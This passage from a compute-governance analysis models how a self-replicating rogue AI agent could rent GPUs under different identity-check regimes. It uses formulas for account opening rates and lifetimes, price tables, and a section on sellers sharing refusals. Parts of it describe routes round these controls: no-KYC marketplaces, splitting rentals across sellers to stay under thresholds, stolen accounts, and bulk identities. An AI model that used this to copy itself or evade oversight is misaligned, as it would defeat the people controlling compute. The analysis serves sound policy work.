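Parks had to convert his cryptocurrency into dollars before he could spend it on a car, so he moved it through exchanges, a payment company and banks, each of which could keep records for investigators. An agent that wants computing power to run more copies of itself would have an easier time in this respect, because it can use the computing power directly. It may not need a bank until it has to pay for something.

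An agent that pays its bills would also avoid the questions Parks faced about his debts. His mining earned less than a third of what the computing was worth, so he could not have paid for it at a profit. An agent doing useful work might cover its costs, and its provider would then see a growing customer with a good payment record. An agent that relied on unpaid bills or stolen cards would attract the same attention as the human fraudsters and would probably have to keep moving between accounts.

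Ho received ten years in prison, which presumably ended his mining and may have discouraged others. A court can't imprison an AI agent, but heavy sentences for human stand-ins might make them harder to find and more expensive.

The largest gap in the evidence is about the strictest checks. Prosecutors mention no live face check in either fraud case, GitHub and Heroku did not require a passport for free accounts, and someone using a stolen key skips the identity check. OpenAI and Anthropic could fill part of this gap by publishing how many applicants fail their document checks and how many verified accounts they later close for fraud.

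## Days, months or a ceiling

Segerie (2024) warned in an AI Alignment Forum essay, *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, that people underrated the danger from AI agents that copy themselves and survive online. In the comments that year, several AI researchers argued about how easily anyone could keep such agents away from GPUs.

Richard Ngo, one of the commenters, was not very worried. He thought crimes by such agents would be hard to stop, but that paying for compute was "relatively easy to stop". Ryan Greenblatt replied that it didn't look easy to him, because someone would have to police rentals as small as a single eight-GPU server. Hjalmar Wijk, who worked on tests of AI agents at METR, wrote that he could buy or rent GPUs "with extremely minimal KYC from tons of different places". Another commenter reported renting three eight-H100 servers a week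 earlier without any KYC.

Ngo and Wijk disagreed less than these quotations suggest. Wijk also thought the world could shut such agents out of most of the GPU supply, and he did not claim that they would ever get 5% of it. He argued only that it might be hard to shut down every agent, even with a concerted effort. Ngo had large operations in mind, and argued that agents using millions of dollars of compute would resemble big criminal organisations, which the authorities have many ways to find. He also assumed some political will, since he thought a world able to pause AI development could easily restrict these agents too.

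Wijk's remark about KYC is still accurate in late 2026, because an agent can rent GPUs from some marketplaces and decentralised networks without showing an identity document. Greenblatt's point also holds, because a server with eight H100s has about 1% of the computing power that triggers the November 2026 chip rule. Nobody has seriously tried to do what Ngo called relatively easy, so his claim remains untested.

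Wijk expected new GPUs to become harder for agents to get as people became more careful with them. This has begun to happen, as chip suppliers now have to ask foreign data centres about their customers. He also pointed out that gaming cards are spread all over the world, but this matters less for an agent with a large model, because gaming cards are poorly suited to running one.

### A formula for accounts that open and close

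How many GPUs an agent can rent depends on three numbers:

- a, the number of accounts it opens per day
- q, the number of GPUs that each account may rent
- L, the average account lifetime in days

Suppose sellers close accounts at random, so that each open account has a one in L chance of closing on any day. If the agent has 100 accounts and L is ten days, it loses about ten accounts a day. Its total grows until it loses accounts as fast as it opens them, which happens at aL accounts. If it starts with none and fills every account, the number of GPUs it holds after t days is:

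capacity = aqL(1 − e^(−t/L))

Here e is about 2.718. In the first few days there are hardly any accounts to close, so the capacity is close to aqt and the account lifetime makes little difference. Later the capacity levels off at aqL, reaching 63% of that ceiling after L days and 95% after 3L days.

Turning the formula round gives the time the agent needs to reach a target of T GPUs:

t = −L × ln(1 − T/(aqL))

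If the target is at or above the ceiling, the agent never reaches it. If sellers review each application for D days before opening the account, an agent that files its applications together waits only D extra days in total. The review lowers the ceiling only if it also reduces the number of accounts that sellers open, the number of GPUs they allow or how long accounts last.

### Three cases with a target of 200 GPUs

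The values in this table are illustrations.

| | Easy sign-up | Few accounts | Slow review, large accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts opened per day (a) | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| GPUs per account (q) | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| Account lifetime (L) | 10 days | 10 days | 90 days |
| Review before opening | None | None | 30 days |
| Ceiling (aqL) | 400 GPUs | 40 GPUs | 2,880 GPUs |
| Time to reach 200 GPUs | 7 days | Never | 36 days |

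With easy sign-up, the agent opens about 35 accounts in the first week and has 25 left at the end. To stay at 200 GPUs, it has to keep opening two or three accounts a day, or about 75 a month.

If the agent can open only one account every two days and nothing else changes, it has about 38 GPUs after a month and 40 after a year, and waiting longer would not get it more.

The agent that faces a 30-day review gets no GPUs for a month and then grows quickly. If sellers approve one application every two days from day 30, the fourth approval comes on day 36 and takes the agent past 200 GPUs. It opens a tenth as many accounts as it would with easy sign-up, but each account is larger and lasts longer, so its ceiling is seven times as high. A seller that reviews new customers carefully and then stops watching them may rent more GPUs to agents than one that reviews nobody but closes suspicious accounts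 quickly.

Sellers can change two of the three numbers after sign-up. Heim and Egan note in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* that a provider can restrict or shut off a customer's compute at any stage. If sellers halve the average account lifetime, they halve the ceiling.

The formula simplifies the timing of account closures. If every account lasted exactly ten days, the agent with easy sign-up would reach 200 GPUs in five days, because none would close before then. A seller might also link 20 accounts through a shared payment card and close them all in one afternoon, in which case the agent would lose most of its capacity.

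### What the money buys

An agent also has to pay for the GPUs that sellers let it rent. At $3 per GPU-hour, a budget of $1,000 a day pays for about 14 GPUs, however many accounts the agent has. Renting 200 GPUs costs $14,400 a day.

Market prices suggest that $3 an hour is about right for an H100. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a price of $2.74 for actual transactions at specialised GPU clouds in mid-October, and a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised offers. Nebius, a specialised cloud company, raised its on-demand price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, an article on Akash's own website, gives $2.73 on Akash and up to about $12.29 at the most expensive large cloud. EconoTimes' *B200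 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) shows that newer chips cost much more than most H100s in late November.

| Chip and price | Price per GPU-hour | GPUs for $1,000 a day | Daily cost of 200 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, actual transactions | $2.74 | 15 | $13,200 |
| H100, assumed here | $3.00 | 14 | $14,400 |
| H100, median advertised | $3.53 | 12 | $16,900 |
| H100, Nebius | $4.50 | 9 | $21,600 |
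| B200 | $9.52 | 4 | $45,700 |
| B300 | $10.85 | 4 | $52,100 |
| H100, most expensive large cloud | $12.29 | 3 | $59,000 |

The newer chips have more memory, so an agent needs fewer of them. Six B200s can hold the one-terabyte model that takes 13 H100s, but they cost $57 an hour, against $36 for the 13 H100s at the transaction price. The B200s would do more work per hour, which might justify the price for an agent with enough paying customers. An agent whose main goal is to keep a copy running would choose the H100s.

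Rising GPU rental prices have held agents back in 2026 without any identity check. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports, citing the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that rental prices have risen by 35% for the H100 and 160% for the H200 since January. A fixed budget therefore buys about a quarter fewer H100s and over 60% fewer H200s than in January. SemiAnalysis attributes the rush for GPUs to a surge in demand for models such as Claude and Kimi, and to AI companies spending newly raised capital.

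The number of copies a given number of GPUs can run depends on the AI model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters, runs on two H100s, so $1,000 a day would pay for about seven copies and 200 GPUs would run 100. Smaller Qwen models run on a single A100, an older chip that costs $1–2 an hour, so $1,000 a day would pay for 20 to 40 copies. If each copy of a compressed 500-billion-parameter model takes one eight-GPU server, 200 GPUs would run 25 copies.

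A stolen frontier model could be far larger. In the 2024 discussion, Wijk considered a model of about ten terabytes, split across 20 servers with eight H100s each. The servers would have to exchange about 32 kilobytes for every token, or piece of a word. A connection of one gigabyte per second would therefore limit them to at most 30,000 tokens a second, and after allowing for waste, he estimated that the chips would be busy 20–25% of the time. He called this borderline and warned that he had made the estimate hastily.

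On those figures, 160 GPUs in 20 servers would run one copy. If each server came from a different account and accounts lasted ten days on average, a seller would close one about every 12 hours, and the copy would stop until the agent replaced the lost server. Short account lifetimes therefore disrupt an agent with a very large model much more than one whose copies each fit on a single server.

The budget could grow beyond $1,000. Suppose the copies earn 10% more than they cost and the agent spends all its income on compute. It could then run 10% more GPUs each day, going from 14 to 200 in four weeks. With easy sign-up, getting the accounts would take only a week, so money would set the delay. The agent would also need enough customers. At 200 GPUs it would have to earn at least $14,400 a day, which is between a third and a half of all the real payments agents were making through x402 in mid-2026.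 Segerie, who was much more worried about these agents than Ngo, also expected their number to level off.

### Which values are measured and which are guesses

| Value | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs per account, marketplace | 26 | Measured: Runpod's default limit of $80 an hour, at $3 per GPU |
| GPUs per new account, large cloud | Often 0 | Measured: published quotas and customers' reports |
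| Price per GPU-hour | $3 | Measured: between the transaction price and the median advertised price |
| Length of review | 30 days | Guess: companies publish times of a few days, but some customers may need a month or two of paid bills |
| Accounts opened per day | 0.5 to 5 | Guess |
| Account lifetime | 10 to 90 days | Guess |

With 26 GPUs per account instead of eight, the agent with easy sign-up reaches 200 GPUs in under two days. The agent that opens one account every two days still never reaches 200, because its ceiling is 130. However, it would now only need to open about 0.8 accounts a day instead of 0.5, and nobody has published figures that could distinguish between those two rates. If automatic increases doubled Runpod's average limit to 52 GPUs, this agent's ceiling would be 260 and it would reach 200 in about 15 days.

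The reseller that Anthropic described provides some indirect evidence on the other two values. It had more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. If its total was steady, the number of accounts it opened per day times their average lifetime was about 20,000. For example, it could have opened 2,000 a day that lasted ten days each, or 200 a day that lasted 100 days. Either rate is far above the five a day assumed here. But an agent that rents GPUs would probably do much worse, because the reseller had human staff and its accounts only gave access to a hosted model.

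The rate also depends heavily on what the seller asks for. In early results from AISI's *RepliBench*, models handled compute sellers' websites and cryptocurrency payments well, but completely failed a simulated check of an identity document and selfie. At that time, an agent might have opened several accounts a day with sellers that asked for an email address, but none with sellers that asked for a document, unless a person helped. AISI expected models to do much better on the identity check soon, because image generators had improved since the test. AISI's later scores are much higher overall, but they don't show how much the identity check result has changed.

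### Why the easiest sufficient route sets the delay

An agent can choose where to rent compute, so the delay depends on the quickest route that can supply the amount it is aiming for. Stricter checks on other routes don't add to the delay.

Suppose an agent can get GPUs by two routes. One is a group of marketplaces where it opens one account every two days, and each account provides 26 GPUs and lasts ten days. The other is a large cloud with the 30-day review and the large accounts from the third case. The agent can get 100 GPUs from the marketplaces in about 15 days, even if the cloud doubles its review to 60 days.

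The marketplaces alone can't supply 200 GPUs, because their ceiling is 130, but the agent can use them while it waits for the cloud. It has about 124 GPUs when the cloud opens its first accounts, and it reaches 200 on about day 32. Using the marketplaces saves it about four days. Almost every extra day of the cloud's review now delays the agent by another day.

On a decentralised network, users can create unlimited wallets, so only the supply of idle hardware limits how much compute they can rent. Akash had about 250 idle GPUs in early 2026. It could supply tens of GPUs quickly if they were of a suitable type, but not thousands.

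Working faster saves an agent much less time where people review applications. With easy sign-up, an agent that works ten times as fast opens 50 accounts a day and reaches 200 GPUs in half a day instead of seven. With the 30-day review, the same speedup only cuts the total from 36 days to about 31, because the review takes just as long. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites METR's finding that the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months. If that continues, easy sign-up will soon cause almost no delay.

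A review has this advantage only while people do it. If agents sent in hundreds of applications, honest customers would also wait longer, and the seller would be tempted to let software decide. An agent might also apply long before it needed the GPUs, in which case the 30-day wait would not delay its work.

### When stolen access makes the count irrelevant

All of this assumes that the agent opens its own accounts. If it takes over a large existing account instead, it gets hundreds of GPUs' worth of service on the first day without any review. The thieves who stole METR's key used about $29,000 of credits a day, enough to rent 400 H100s at $3 an hour each. None of the three cases reaches that level within a week.

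The credits stolen from METR paid for a hosted model, so the thieves could not have used them to rent servers. A stolen cloud account with a high quota could be used that way. Agents that break into other people's machines and copy themselves there, as models did in the tests in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, don't deal with a seller. Identity checks at the point of sale have no effect on either route.

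### What sellers gain by sharing refusals

Each cloud provider's records cover only its own sales. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies this as the main limitation of such records, and notes that a customer that one provider turns away can split its compute among several others or go to another country. Egan and Heim suggested that providers count the chip-hours each customer uses and raise a warning at set fractions of a threshold, but each provider's count would also cover only its own sales. An agent with 200 GPUs uses 4,800 GPU-hours a day, but if it splits them evenly among 25 sellers, each seller records only 192.

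Now suppose that every seller requires an identity document, and that the agent can obtain i usable identities per day through stand-ins or theft. It uses each identity at S sellers, so it opens iS accounts a day and its ceiling is iSqL GPUs. With 26 GPUs per account, a ten-day account lifetime and five sellers, one identity gives it 130 GPUs for ten days, or 1,300 GPU-days.

If the sellers tell one another whom they have refused or removed, the first closure ends all five accounts. With five accounts open at once, the first closure comes after two days on average instead of ten. The agent could instead use the identity at one seller at a time, but the first closure would then make the identity useless at the others. Either way, the agent gets 260 GPU-days from the identity. Sharing this information therefore divides the agent's ceiling by the number of sellers that would otherwise have accepted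 the same identity.

This works only if the sellers share account closures as well as failed applications, because a list of failed applicants would not include a stand-in who had passed every check. The sellers also have to act on the list quickly. If they took a week, the identity in this example would provide about 780 GPU-days, three times as much as if they acted immediately.

Acquirers already do something like this with merchants through Mastercard's list. Compute sellers would first have to deal with the antitrust limits that Egan and Heim mentioned, and with the effect of mistakes. A customer whom one cloud wrongly rejects can now go to another, but with a shared list might lose access to all of them. If the sellers had a million customers and wrongly refused one in a thousand, they would shut out 1,000 honest customers, including victims of identity theft whose names an agent had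 used. A workable scheme would need a quick appeal process, which agents would also try to use.

### Estimates by size and coverage

The next table applies the formula to 30, 300 and 3,000 GPUs under three levels of coverage. In each case an account may rent 26 GPUs and lasts ten days on average.

- Under present coverage, the agent opens five accounts a day with sellers that don't ask for an identity document.
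- If all compute sellers checked identities, the agent would find one usable identity every two days and use it at five sellers, which gives 2.5 accounts a day.
- If the sellers also shared refusals and closures, each identity would be good for one account.

The table assumes checks on every account at every seller, including marketplaces and decentralised networks, which goes further than most proposals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for example, proposes that large cloud providers verify customers above a threshold and deny further compute to those who remain unverified. Small rentals would be exempt, as they would under Egan and Heim's scheme.

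| GPUs held | Daily cost | Present coverage (ceiling 1,300) | Checks by all sellers (ceiling 650) | Checks and sharing (ceiling 130) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $2,160 | 6 hours | 11 hours | 3 days |
| 300 | $21,600 | 3 days | 6 days | Never |
| 3,000 | $216,000 | Never | Never | Never |

These times assume that the agent already has the money, that GPUs are available and that it has started finding identities. Human review at every seller would lengthen every entry except "never" by the time the review takes. The estimates cover only agents that run their own models. An agent that uses a hosted model at $1 an hour per copy can run about 41 copies on $1,000 a day, and the relevant checks are the model seller's.

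The agent can get tens of GPUs at every level of coverage, and identity checks delay it by a few days at most. This estimate depends on an uncertain assumption about how often the agent can find a usable identity. If a document and a live face check reduced this to one identity a month, the ceiling with sharing would be about nine GPUs, so the agent could not keep even 30. Without sharing, the ceiling would be 43, and the agent would take about 12 days to reach 30. A check that strong, combined with sharing, could therefore stop even small populations. Sellers have not published the failure rates needed to judge whether their checks are that strong.

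If the scheme had a large exemption, such as one for decentralised networks, an agent could rent any suitable GPUs that were idle on those networks, and renting 30 would again take less than a day.

The level of coverage matters most when the agent wants hundreds of GPUs, but these results are also the most sensitive to the assumptions. Under present coverage the agent needs three days to reach 300 GPUs, but if it could open only one account a day instead of five, it could never exceed 260. The ceiling would also be 260 if all sellers checked identities and the agent could use each identity at only two sellers. With sharing, whether the agent ever reaches 300 GPUs depends on how long accounts last. If a verified account lasted 30 days because the seller trusted it more, the ceiling would rise to 390 and the agent would reach 300 GPUs after about 44 days. Identity checks could therefore delay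 the agent by days or weeks, or keep it below 300 GPUs permanently, and the outcome depends more on how quickly sellers close bad accounts than on any other step they control.

Thousands of GPUs are out of reach in all three columns, but under present coverage the identity checks are only a small part of the reason. An agent that opened 20 accounts a day instead of five would have a ceiling of 5,200 GPUs and could reach 3,000 in about nine days, if it could pay $216,000 a day and find that many for rent. Ho, whose fraud is the largest in the court records, obtained about $33,000 of service a day, enough to rent roughly 460 H100s. Three thousand GPUs would be about 15% of Runpod's estimated fleet, in a year when customers had booked most new capacity in advance.

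Ngo's argument is strongest at this size. An agent with 3,000 GPUs would spend about $6.5 million a month, and would need a large illegal income or a great many satisfied customers, both of which attract attention. Under universal checks, it would also need about 70 new identities a month to keep that many GPUs, or nearly 350 if the sellers shared refusals. The result would change if the agent could get identities in bulk, for example from a reseller with thousands of verified accounts, or if it found one large company willing to rent the GPUs on its behalf. That company would need only one account with a high quota, and the seller might welcome the business.
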